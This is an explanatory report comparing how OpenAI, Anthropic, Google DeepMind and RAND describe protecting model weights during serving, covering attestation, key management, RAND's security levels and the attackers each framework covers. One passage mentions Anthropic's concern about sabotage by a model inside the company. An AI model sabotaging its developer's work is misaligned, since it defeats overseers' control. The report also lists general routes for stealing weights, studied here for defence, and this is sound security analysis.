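# How OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and RAND describe the security of AI model serving

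## Why model weights are exposed during serving, and how they can be protected

Serving an AI model, also called inference, means running the trained model to answer users' requests. Securing it means protecting the machines that run the model, in particular against someone copying the model off them. A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, has an architecture, which fixes the order of the mathematical operations, and weights, the numbers produced by training that those operations use. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, puts the largest models at hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) estimated that frontier models, the most capable of their time, take up terabytes of storage.

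Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running it. RAND cited estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, compared with less than half a cent to process a thousand tokens (word fragments). A thief with the weights avoids the cost of training and can run the model without the developer's safeguards, but still needs chips and knowledge of the architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal. According to RAND, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time, and arguably two, had permanently leaked by 2024.

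OpenAI stated in 2025 that it applies a security framework covering information security, governance and physical infrastructure to every model it deploys. Anthropic named more specific measures the same year in its report on ASL-3, a tier of safeguards whose security measures guard mainly against non-state attackers. Google DeepMind aligns its security levels with the goals of RAND's levels but not with RAND's concrete measures, according to a passage quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). RAND is a nonprofit research institute that serves no models, so its texts provide standards and designs rather than accounts of practice.

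### Why the weights cannot stay encrypted or offline

A company can encrypt model weights in storage and in transit between machines, but it has to decrypt them to run the model, because inference involves multiplying by their actual values. Homomorphic encryption would avoid this by allowing computation on encrypted data, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in 2025 that it was not yet usable at the scale and speed of AI inference.

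The weights also stay exposed for a long time. Models run on accelerators, which are chips such as GPUs, Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US standards agency NIST, note that accelerators often have to reload the model's parameters to produce a single token. So in practice, a serving machine, here called a weight-holding node, holds decrypted weights in fast memory for as long as it serves the model.

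Other valuable secrets are easier to guard than model weights because they can be kept offline. OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (2024) compares weights with the keys of root certificate authorities, the organizations at the top of the system browsers use to recognize genuine websites. An authority can keep its root key permanently offline, split it so that several people must come together to use it, and put it under physical guard. Cryptocurrency owners can similarly keep the keys to their coins offline in a "cold wallet". OpenAI argued that weights are different because nearly all of their usefulness to society comes from online use, which requires letting anyone with a connection send requests to the infrastructure that hosts them.

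Some keys have to be used online, and special chips can store and use them internally so that the key never leaves the chip. OpenAI pointed out that these chips can perform only a limited set of operations. Signing a message is a short calculation with a small key, whereas inference runs terabytes of numbers through many accelerators at once. RAND suggested that someone build a device with an interface for machine learning that is otherwise like a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which banks and certificate authorities keep keys.

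How widely OpenAI's argument applies depends on who uses the model. RAND made the same assumption about online availability, but only for the commercial context. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft from a nonprofit group of engineers and security specialists. They expect that as AI research becomes automated, more of a frontier model's value will come from work inside the company than from customers. Their design puts that internal work on a network with no external connections. The need to be online therefore comes from selling access to the public, and a developer that kept its best model for its own researchers could avoid much of the problem.

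As a commercial model's service grows, so does the number of places to defend. According to a company statement quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic serves Claude on Trainium, NVIDIA GPUs and Google TPUs, and each platform needs its own optimizations. RAND considered weights at risk in five settings: training, research on trained models, use inside the company, serving to customers, and installation on another organization's premises. Even a good account of the serving machines therefore doesn't cover copies of the weights elsewhere.

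### The path of a request

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data center into four zones, for access, computing, storage and management. A real company's layout may differ from this generic plan, but the plan is enough to follow one request from the user to the weights and back.

1. A node starts up. Before it can answer anyone, it copies the encrypted weights from the storage zone and requests the decryption key from a key management system (KMS), a service that holds keys and decrypts only for requesters that its policy allows. *Attested key release* acts here: the KMS grants the request only after checking a statement, signed by the node's hardware, of which code the node is running.
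2. A user sends a request. It crosses the internet to the developer's application programming interface (API), the public entrance. An AI gateway in the access zone checks the user's credentials, applies usage limits, filters the content and passes the request on.
3. The request reaches a weight-holding node in the computing zone. *Isolation* acts on this link and on every other connection to the node. A well-isolated node accepts traffic from the gateway and a few internal services, has no route of its own to the internet, and keeps its memory out of reach of other customers' programs.
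4. The accelerators compute the reply token by token, with the decrypted weights in memory.
5. The reply travels back through the gateway to the user. *Egress control* acts on this exit and on any other way out of the computing zone, by restricting where data may go or how fast.

The fourth control, *access by people*, applies outside this path. Engineers in the management zone install software, change network settings and repair machines. Many servers also have a small separate processor that lets administrators control them remotely, beneath the operating system. Someone with this access, or with a stolen login that grants it, doesn't need to go through the public interface. Developers can give fewer people this access and require two-party authorization, in which a second person must approve a sensitive action.

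The weights don't need to leave the node during this exchange, since only text goes in and out. Replies are also far smaller than the weights. If a reply takes up 4,000 bytes, one terabyte equals 250 million replies. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that people can memorize an algorithm and pass it on in conversation but can't do so with terabytes of weights, and that so much data is harder to take out unnoticed. It lists the main networks, the management networks and covert channels as possible exits. A limit on outgoing data can hinder theft through the main and management networks while letting replies pass, but it has to be high enough to allow for the many replies a busy service sends.

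A customer can also imitate a model without access to its weights by sending it many queries and training a smaller model on the answers. Guo and Tomlinson classify this technique, called distillation, as a threat the gateway has to detect. Securing the node that holds the weights does little to prevent distillation because the attacker's queries look legitimate.

### Trusted execution environments, attestation and key management

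On an ordinary server, anyone who controls the operating system can read the memory of the programs it runs, whether that is an administrator, a cloud provider's engineer or an intruder. A trusted execution environment (TEE) prevents this. The hardware sets aside an area whose memory even the core of the operating system cannot read, and it disables the debugging tools that would let an outsider watch or alter the program inside. For AI, the protected area must also include the accelerator, which is a separate chip from the main processor. Some accelerators, such as NVIDIA's H100, have their own protection and can receive encrypted data. Others can only be attached to a TEE on the main processor, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic call "not airtight" because the data travel to the accelerator unencrypted. Built-in protection also has gaps. Thiergart and colleagues report that NVIDIA's later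 Blackwell chips still depend on a TEE in the main processor for memory isolation, and that commercial threat models leave out physical attacks.

Attestation lets a remote party check what is running inside a TEE. As the machine starts, its hardware computes hashes, or short fingerprints, of the low-level startup process, the operating system and the program. It puts these hashes in a document and signs it with a key built into the hardware. The remote party checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the software it expects. A tampered program produces a different hash. Attestation depends on the signing key staying secret, and it shows only that the expected code is running. If that code has a flaw through which weights can leak, the attestation will still pass, so Pattern Labs and Anthropic want the parties involved to be able to audit the source code and confirm that the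 finished program matches it.

With a KMS, other programs don't have to look after long-lived keys. Usually, one key encrypts the weights, and a second key, which stays inside the KMS, encrypts the first. A reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic sketches how the first key could be released. The node sends the KMS the encrypted first key and its attestation, which includes a temporary public key belonging to the node. The KMS checks the attestation, decrypts the first key, encrypts it again with the temporary public key and sends it back. Programs outside the TEE carry the messages but cannot read the key. To decrypt the weights, an attacker now needs permission under the KMS's policy instead of a copy of the key. This is safer only if attackers can't change the policy, and someone who takes over an administrator's account at the cloud provider may be able to add themselves to it with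 a simple edit.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

Whether these protections are enough depends on the attacker. RAND sorted attackers into five "operational capacities", OC1 to OC5, by the people, time and money behind a single operation. It defined a matching security level for each, SL1 to SL5. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, kept the scale but renamed the security levels for weights as WSL1 to WSL5.

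| Attacker category | Roughly comparable to | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | SL1: can likely thwart amateur attempts |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | SL2: can likely thwart most professional opportunistic efforts |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with fewer resources but significant access | SL3: can likely thwart syndicates or insiders |
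| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from various professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | SL4: can likely thwart most such operations |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the top institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure | SL5: could plausibly be claimed to thwart most such operations |

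RAND defines each security level by the attacker it should withstand. After interviewing 32 experts, it also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the measures the level would require at a minimum. The SL2 benchmark includes keeping all keys in a KMS, and SL3 adds approval by several people for sensitive access. SL4 adds hardware limits on the rate of output and, where available, confidential computing, which means computing inside an attested TEE. SL5 adds storage on a completely isolated network. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but agreed less about each higher level. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A developer that says it has reached SL4 is therefore telling readers more about the attacker it has in mind than about a settled set of measures.

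RAND found overwhelming agreement on only a few points, one of which was the use of confidential computing, though the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also recommend it in their paper, but their recommendation is not independent of RAND's, because the chief executive of Pattern Labs (now called Irregular) co-wrote the RAND report.

RAND considered SL5 out of reach in 2024. In *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), RAND proposes a purpose-built facility for serving models at that level and states that it could be built today with proven technology. The facility would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so it could hardly support a public chatbot with millions of users. Because of these restrictions, RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

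RAND's 2024 report lists 38 attack vectors in nine categories, from unpatched software and stolen passwords to bribery, compromised suppliers and armed break-ins. Eight were probably beyond attackers up to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. Many are separate routes to the same weights, and RAND warned that extra effort against one category does not make up for a gap in another. A developer could release keys only to attested machines and cap every outgoing connection, and still have the weights stolen from a less secure copy on another server.

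## Telling practice from proposal in the published documents

A thief needs only one poorly guarded copy of the weights, so anyone judging a security description has to know which machines it covers and whether the protections exist yet. Companies seldom make this easy to tell. On a single page, a developer may use much the same tone for a control it already operates and one it hopes to build or wants the whole industry to adopt.

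### How to classify a statement

Almost every document mixes several kinds of statement, so this section classifies each statement about each control separately. There are five classes, and a statement can belong to more than one.

| Class | What it means | Typical wording |
|---|---|---|
| In use | The developer operates the control now | "we have implemented", "requires" |
| Planned | The developer intends to add it | "we will", "over time, we expect" |
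| Recommended | Someone ought to adopt it, or could | "should", "can enable" |
| Conditional | It applies once a model reaches some level of capability | "for models reaching" a threshold |
| Absent | The document does not mention it | none |

"Absent" means that the document doesn't mention a control, though the company may have it and choose not to disclose it. In *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), for example, OpenAI says that it has controls for detecting intruders and that it is deliberately withholding the details.

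The procedure has four steps:

1. Find the main verb, its subject, and any heading or introductory sentence that governs it, and choose the class. If the wording allows two readings, record the weaker one unless another passage settles the matter.
2. Write down the date, and check whether the developer has since published a newer version.
3. Note whether the statement covers serving machines, research machines or both. If the developer writes only of systems that contain weights, the entry is "not separated".
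4. Copy any qualifier, such as "preliminary", a permitted exception or a redaction.

Anthropic's account of its limits on outgoing data shows why each statement has to be classified separately. In its 2025 report *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, the company wrote that it had implemented "preliminary" limits, so these were already in use. Its plan was less certain: it expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult. It also wrote that it might eventually have to keep weights on networks with no outside connection, which was a possibility rather than a plan. A reader who remembered only the discussion of disconnected networks would badly misjudge Anthropic's security in 2025.

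Most statements of practice become less reliable over time, since a company that changes a control has no duty to correct an old blog post. Anthropic, however, publishes a Risk Report every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. It commits either to keep its practice in line with the last report or to disclose noteworthy deviations, generally in the next one. A control listed in a Risk Report is therefore still good evidence of practice some months later, though a change can go unreported between reports.

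### OpenAI's GPU passage, sentence by sentence

In May 2024, in the post that compared weights with root keys, OpenAI proposed six security measures for AI infrastructure. The first was trusted computing for accelerators, which would extend attestation and memory protection from the main processor to the GPU. The passage is easy to mistake for an account of OpenAI's own machines. Its main sentences run as follows:

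1. OpenAI began with confidential computing, which it wrote "offers the promise" of protecting weights. The subject is a technology, and the verb concerns its future.
2. The next sentence introduces a list of properties that hardware protection "has the potential to achieve". Everything in the list falls under these words.
3. GPUs "can be cryptographically attested". Quoted alone, this could pass for a fact about OpenAI's GPUs. In its place in the list, it is a potential property of GPUs in general.
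4. GPUs with built-in cryptography "can enable" weights to stay encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU. "Can" reports what such hardware makes possible, without any word on whether OpenAI uses it.
5. This "adds an important layer" of defense if an attacker compromises the host machine or the storage. The verb is now in the plain present tense, which makes this the most misleading sentence to quote. But "this" refers to the arrangement in the sentence before, which is only possible.
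6. GPUs with their own cryptographic identities could let a developer encrypt weights for particular GPUs. "Fully realized", the idea would stop anyone else's GPUs from decrypting them. The qualifier concedes that nobody had got that far.
7. OpenAI closed by calling the technology "still nascent" and its success "far from given". Early versions were only just reaching the market.

The entry for this passage is "recommended, May 2024, serving and research". OpenAI wrote at the end of the post that it was building and investing to achieve these goals, so some work was under way, but that describes effort rather than a finished control. By contrast, the fifth of the six measures, on using AI for defense, includes a practice that is clearly in use. OpenAI reported, with itself as the subject and the verb in the present tense, that it uses its own models to analyze security data too voluminous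 for human analysts.

The Decoder's *OpenAI prepares its AI safety infrastructure for "advanced AI"* gave a slightly firmer version of the passage. It changed "can enable" to a goal of ensuring that weights stay encrypted until loaded. It also reported that OpenAI was working on implementing the measures, and suggested that they might offer a glimpse of the protections for GPT-5, then the company's next large model. The article never claimed that the controls were in place, but a reader could easily mistake the suggestion about GPT-5 for a description of how OpenAI protects that model.

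The Decoder's more serious change was to leave out an exception to network isolation. It wrote that AI systems should be able to operate offline, but OpenAI had added that this kind of control does not fit every use and gave internet-facing tools as an example. Without that exception, the measure seems to cover serving a model to the public through a chatbot, which is an internet-facing tool.

### What each developer's documents contain

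OpenAI is most specific about machines that do not serve the public. In a June 2024 post, it described its research supercomputers mostly in the present tense. It named the products it builds on (Microsoft's Azure cloud and the Kubernetes software for managing workloads). It also said that outgoing traffic is blocked except to listed destinations, and that several people must approve any access to stored weights. The post covers the training of new models, mainly the protection of unreleased weights, and does not describe the machines that run ChatGPT.

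In the same post, OpenAI introduced its list of weight protections with the words "may include", so the first step would treat the whole list as possibilities. Other passages in the post resolve most of the doubt, because OpenAI stated the approval rule and the block on outgoing traffic there without a hedge. The private network connection to the storage that holds the weights is less certain, because outside the hedged list OpenAI wrote only that it uses such connections extensively where they are offered.

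OpenAI did address serving in its 2025 statement for OpenAI for Countries, a program for building AI infrastructure with other governments. The security framework for its deployed models includes hardware-backed security, cryptographic safeguards and "zero-trust architecture", meaning systems that check each request even if it comes from inside the company's network. These measures count as in use, but "hardware-backed security" could mean anything from the physical keys employees log in with to attested GPUs, so the statement doesn't show that the GPU proposal of 2024 had become practice by 2025.

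OpenAI also has a policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists the framework's second version among twelve such policies. One element METR identifies in them is a capability threshold, beyond which a model would pose severe risks and require new mitigations. A measure tied to such a threshold is conditional, so treating it as practice requires separate evidence that a model crossed the threshold and that the company then applied the measure.

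Anthropic names more controls that it operates than the other two companies do, but it rarely separates serving from research. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, lists ten security controls in the present tense. Some are precise, such as a rule that privileged cloud accounts must log in again every hour. Anthropic marked one of the ten, approval by a second person, as having redacted content. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary on rud.is, the August report lists the same ten controls, but Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without identifying which six. All ten still count as in use, but any one of them is more likely than not to have a hidden caveat.

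In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), posted at the end of August, Anthropic reported newer measures, including setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. It did not say whether "our computing clusters" includes the ones that serve Claude. It also reported reducing the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data, but gave no figures.

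The June 2025 paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic presents a reference design that Anthropic considers sound. It does not describe how Anthropic serves Claude, though readers could easily assume it does because Anthropic co-wrote it.

The Responsible Scaling Policy can be misread in a similar way. It has a table with one column for Anthropic's own plans and another for what the whole industry should do. For AI that could help a well-resourced team develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with RAND's SL4. In the column for its own plans, it promises protections at least as strong as ASL-3. Anthropic wrote that it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations unilaterally, so the SL4 passage is not an Anthropic commitment.

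Google's statements concern a policy and a product. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of its policy on severe risks, recommends security levels for models that reach certain thresholds. It also reports that the company already implements "state-of-the-art security mitigations" and subjects Google's infrastructure to penetration testing, or simulated attacks. In an earlier announcement, Google DeepMind (2025) wrote that it applies mitigations before models reach the thresholds, as part of normal development. These statements describe current practice but name almost no specific protections. Google announced the product, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It is already in use, serving Gemini models for some consumer features on attested hardware, but its purpose is to keep users' data private rather than to prevent the theft of weights.

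Every measure in RAND's reports is a recommendation, since RAND serves no models.

The table records the main class of each document. It also includes the first version of Google DeepMind's framework, from 2024.

| Document | Date | Main class | Machines covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, six measures | May 2024 | Recommended; use of models to analyze security data is in use | Both |
| OpenAI, research supercomputers | June 2024 | In use | Research |
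| OpenAI, OpenAI for Countries | May 2025 | In use, with little detail | Serving |
| Anthropic, ASL-3 report | May 2025 | In use; tighter limits on outgoing data planned | Not separated |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic, confidential inference | June 2025 | Recommended (reference design) | Serving |
| Anthropic, Risk Report | February 2026 | In use; one control partly redacted | Not separated |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | July 2026 | Planned for Anthropic, recommended for the industry; both conditional | Not separated |
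| Anthropic, Risk Report, as described by rud.is | August 2026 | In use; caveats on six of ten controls redacted | Not separated |
| Anthropic, security update | August 2026 | In use | Not separated |
| Google DeepMind, framework 1.0 | May 2024 | Conditional | Both |
| Google, Private AI Compute | November 2025 | In use, for users' data | Serving |
| Google DeepMind, framework 3.1 | April 2026 | Conditional and recommended; general statements in use | Not separated |
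| RAND, *Securing AI Model Weights* | 2024 | Recommended | Both |
| RAND, *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* | August 2026 | Recommended (reference design) | Serving |

Specific statements about weight security tend to concern research machines or an unspecified mix of research and serving machines. Those that clearly cover serving tend to be general or to describe proposed designs. A partial exception is the requirement in Anthropic's ASL-3 report that outside partners have security controls equivalent to Anthropic's own, including multi-factor login, code review by several people and approval of access for model deployments. This requirement is directly relevant to serving because cloud companies also offer Claude to their customers.

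### From listed controls to stated goals

In their policies, two of the developers also used to promise named controls for each level of protection, but they now mostly state what the protection should achieve.

The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, set out five security levels. Google DeepMind matched four of them approximately to levels on a scale from a RAND working paper.

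| Level | Named measures | Rough RAND equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Multi-factor login, basic access control, secure software development, simulated attacks | None given |
| 1: Controlled access | Locked-down storage for models, verifiable records of each model's origin, hardened machine learning platforms, separation of development models from production models | Level 3 |
| 2: Lockdown of unilateral access | Platforms that stop anyone outside the core research team from reaching raw weights alone, except for business need | Levels 3 to 4 |
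| 3: High-trust developer environments | Access to models only through hardened, tamper-resistant workstations with extra logging | Level 4 |
| 4: Advanced protection | TPUs with confidential computing, separate hardware for training and serving high-value models, as little trusted software and hardware as possible; people generally cannot reach the weights at all | Level 5 |

The ladder listed measures that "may be applied", so it did not show how Google protected Gemini. It was useful because it was concrete enough for an outsider to ask yes-or-no questions, such as whether a given model ran on TPUs with confidential computing.

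Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (February 2025) recommends the minimum security level that the whole field should apply at each Critical Capability Level, the company's term for a threshold at which a model could contribute to severe harm. The first version of the framework had left open how much protection a dangerous model needs.

By version 3.1, in April 2026, Google DeepMind had replaced its own security levels with ones that follow RAND's goals. It recommends "Security Level 2+" for models that could help with weapons, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. This level starts from RAND's SL2 and adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside governments, with examples that "may include" background checks and round-the-clock incident response. Level 3 is for models that have substantially sped up AI development, and level 4 is for models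 that can fully automate the work of AI research teams. A footnote on level 4 mentions isolating weights, better data center security and a smaller attack surface. The description no longer includes TPUs with confidential computing or dedicated serving hardware, and the framework doesn't show whether Google dropped the idea, built it or stopped mentioning it.

The level numbers have changed meaning too. Level 2 in the 2024 version corresponded roughly to RAND's levels 3 to 4, whereas Security Level 2+ in the 2026 version starts from RAND's level 2. A reader who compares only the numbers would wrongly think the standard had risen.

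Google DeepMind's recommended security level is not binding, even after a model crosses a threshold. The company can accept the risk if it has applied that level, or if it judges its security adequate for another reason, such as matching what other developers apply to similar models. So if Google announced that a model had reached the threshold for level 4, an outsider couldn't infer that level 4 protections were in place.

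Anthropic changed how it defines its ASL tiers in February 2026. In an appendix to its Risk Report, it explained that earlier editions of its policy had defined the tiers by both high-level goals and lists of required controls, and that it had found the lists "overly rigid". It kept the tiers and now describes ASL-3 by its aims, including strong protection against most attackers' attempts to steal weights. In the July 2026 version of the policy, Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the industry, where it asks developers to make a strong argument that their systems are safe instead of meeting a fixed level.

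Outsiders lost less from Anthropic's change than from Google DeepMind's. Anthropic moved its named controls from the policy, where they were requirements, to the Risk Reports, where they are descriptions. Readers no longer have a commitment about future controls, but they still get a list of those in use. Google DeepMind's framework has no such list to replace its old tiers.

#### What speaks for the change

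Security technology and attackers change quickly, so a fixed list of controls can force a company to maintain one that no longer helps. Google DeepMind expects the concrete measures behind each level to "evolve substantially". It also notes that RAND described its benchmarks as informational and not as a compliance regime, so a company that adopts only RAND's goals can claim to be using the scale as RAND intended. Hardware also differs between companies, and a requirement written for Google's TPUs would make little sense for a developer that, like Anthropic, also uses other chips.

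Companies can also satisfy a list without becoming much safer. Anthropic's earlier ASL-3 standard anticipated that 5 to 10 percent of employees would work on security. In May 2025 the company reported 5.2 percent, including "security-adjacent" roles. That narrowly met the target, but it is weak evidence of how hard the weights would be to steal.

#### What an outside reader loses

Even so, outsiders could compare Anthropic's staffing number with its target and object to the way the company had counted. They can't check a goal such as being "highly protected against most attackers" in the same way, because whether a company has met it is a judgment that, in practice, the company makes about itself. Anthropic concedes in its policy that one developer's idea of good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomes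 the move to Security Level 2+ but criticizes the framework for relying on internal judgment with little external accountability.

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), argues more generally for rules fixed in advance. He wants developers to honor their thresholds even when they think a particular case should not count, because a company rushing to release a model will find reasons why it doesn't. He accepts that developers must sometimes be able to loosen a rule, or they would never dare to write a strict one, but he thinks loosening one should be much harder than it is. His argument is about capability thresholds, and it applies at least as well to security controls. A developer has to change a public document to drop a control listed there, but if it has promised only a goal, it can drop the control and claim it still meets the goal.

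Someone outside the company could judge whether it has met its goals. Anthropic's policy provides for external reviewers who would see Risk Reports with almost nothing redacted and publish their assessment, including of the redactions. A full review is mandatory only if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Otherwise, it happens only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body at Anthropic, requests it. The Trust had not requested a review when the August 2026 report came out with its six hidden caveats.

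## Which attackers each description is meant to stop

Two developers can publish the same controls but claim protection against different attackers. Suppose both require a second employee to approve access to the weights, but one offers this as protection against criminals who steal passwords and the other as protection against foreign intelligence services. If an intelligence service recruits two employees at each company to approve each other's requests, both companies lose their weights, but only the second company's claim is false. The attacker a company names also determines how to test the control. The first company could test it with stolen passwords, while the second would also have to test it against bribed staff and previously unknown software flaws.

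The table compares the attackers each developer names with RAND's categories. Google DeepMind itself ties its levels to RAND's scale, but the placement of Anthropic's ASL-3 is inferred from its stated scope. ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, despite the similar name.

| Statement | Attackers it covers | Approximate place on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ASL-3 (in use) | Most non-state attackers, and insiders who cannot get access to systems that process weights | Between SL2 and SL3 |
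| Google DeepMind, Security Level 2+ (recommended) | RAND's SL2 attackers, with added measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers | Between SL2 and SL3 |
| Google DeepMind, Security Levels 3 and 4 (recommended) | The attackers in RAND's matching levels | SL3 and SL4 |
| OpenAI, measures for deployed models (in use) | Not clear from the measures | Cannot be placed |

### Anthropic's ASL-3

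In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic named cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies among the attackers that ASL-3 should stop. It excluded three groups:

- State-sponsored programs that specifically target Anthropic, for example by compromising an insider or using a new chain of attacks.
- About ten non-state groups that have a state's backing or comparable resources and can build new attacks on zero-days, which are flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about.
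- "Sophisticated insiders".

Anthropic defines sophisticated insiders by their access, not their skill. They are people who have standing access to "systems that process model weights" or can request temporary access. A researcher who could apply for an hour's access qualifies even if they never apply. A skilled hacker in the accounts department who cannot get this access counts as unsophisticated, and ASL-3 should stop that person.

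The exclusion therefore removes the employees best placed to steal the weights, but Anthropic's defenses still have to stop outsiders who use those employees' accounts. A criminal gang that steals an engineer's password, for example, remains in scope, and gangs often break in this way.

ASL-3 falls short of RAND's SL3 because RAND's OC3 category includes both cybercrime syndicates and employees with significant access, while Anthropic's scope covers the syndicates but excludes most of those employees.

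The February report is less clear about whether state attackers are in scope. One appendix excludes only state programs that specifically target Anthropic, so a government's mass phishing campaign would be in scope. Another describes the protections as covering non-state actors and unsophisticated insiders, which leaves out every state. The difference matters little in practice, because a defense that stops mass phishing by criminals should also stop mass phishing by a government.

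The scope also depends on the model. In February 2026, Anthropic required ASL-3 protections for Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 but not for the less capable Haiku 4.5. Customers who rely on ASL-3 have to check that it applies to the model they use.

#### Why Anthropic excluded more insiders

Before May 2025, the only insiders Anthropic's policy explicitly excluded from the attackers it was meant to stop were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", so it did not rule out protection against an engineer who stole weights for money. Version 2.2, effective May 14, 2025, amended a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones, according to Anthropic's page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic activated ASL-3 for the first time that month.

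In the policy's changelog, Anthropic based the change on the harms it was trying to prevent. For chemical and biological weapons, it was concerned about large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to result from a universal jailbreak (a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards) than from theft. It said the few employees who might be able to steal a model did not significantly affect the risk. For models that can automate AI research, it was mainly concerned about sabotage by the model inside the company, which requires no theft.

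Anthropic's point about the small number of employees is weak, because a single employee who posted the weights online could give a model without safeguards to everyone with the hardware to run it. Its reasoning holds only if such a leak is unlikely, which depends on employees' motives and on how well Anthropic's controls work against them.

#### The August 2026 report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on August 14, 2026, covering the period up to July 15, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. rud.is says ASL-3 is still meant to stop cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate espionage, but not sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-day attacks.

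Anthropic mainly changed how it describes the gap. In February, it wrote that defending against the excluded attackers would take more investment in security than it had yet made. In August, according to a paraphrase by rud.is, it said that no frontier AI developer, itself included, currently meets that standard. Outsiders have little means of checking this claim, because it covers competitors' private systems. Google DeepMind's framework doesn't contradict it, because the framework only recommends protection against state operations for models that can automate AI research.

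Anthropic also expects weights to become harder to protect, for three reasons that rud.is reports:

- New computing capacity comes from several providers, some with less mature security than others.
- Models are improving faster than defenses, so attackers are becoming more capable.
- As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse or copy a model through the public interface, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison.

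If this is right, stopping the same attackers will take more work each year, because the criminals ASL-3 is meant to stop will have better tools and more machines to attack.

### Google DeepMind's Security Level 2+

Google DeepMind recommends Security Level 2+ for models that people could misuse to cause severe harm. Its examples of added measures include a dedicated team for insider risk, checks of training data for tampering, and sandboxes for processing untrusted inputs. It also suggests simulating attacks by well-resourced adversaries, including "advanced persistent threat" groups, which often means state-backed hackers. A company can run these simulations without claiming that it could stop a real attack by such a group.

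RAND's SL3 is also aimed at well-resourced criminals and insiders, so it may seem odd that Google DeepMind stops at 2+. Its explanation for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is that the people whom a model would help most have low to medium resources. They are unlikely to be as capable of stealing weights as RAND's OC3 groups. Google DeepMind gives a different reason for each capability:

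| What the model can do | Recommended level | Google DeepMind's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Help low- to medium-resourced actors cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | 2+ | A leak could be highly damaging, but these actors are unlikely to be highly capable thieves |
| Help enough with high-impact cyberattacks to cause severe harm | 2+ | States may want the model, but automated defense and social adaptation could limit the harm |
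| Systematically change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, causing severe harm | 2+ | The harm would develop more slowly, and society could defend itself in other ways |
| Substantially speed up AI progress, as shown by actual use | 3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models, though the speedup depends on more than the weights |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at about the same cost | 4 | A thief with enough computing power could soon reach far more dangerous capabilities |

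Google DeepMind accepts that well-resourced states might want a model that could help with cyberattacks. It still recommends a security level that isn't designed to stop them, because it thinks a higher one would harm innovation too much. The level is therefore not a forecast of who will attack, and a customer who sees "2+" shouldn't infer that Google DeepMind expects only criminals and insiders to try.

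Google DeepMind and Anthropic both base their security partly on who could do more harm with the model. This works less well for leaks than for cases where the thief is also the user, because a capable thief can pass the weights to people who could never have stolen them. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a leak could be highly damaging but doesn't explain why the thief and the user would be the same person.

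Google DeepMind's target covers more insiders than Anthropic's because Security Level 2+ has no exemption for employees with access to weights. Its examples of security measures include identity checks on people with sensitive access. But Google DeepMind promises less about the result, saying only that the added measures should "address risks" from insiders and well-resourced groups, while Anthropic aims to be highly protected against the attackers its target covers.

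#### Matching other developers' security

Google DeepMind can replace the recommended level with security that matches or exceeds that of other models with similar capabilities or risk profiles. It can also judge that the benefits of openly releasing the weights outweigh the risks.

There is a reasonable case for the matching clause. If several companies have equally dangerous models, a thief can target the least protected one, so expensive security at Google alone would do little for society. Google DeepMind similarly believes that its recommendations in general will be effective only if the whole field follows them.

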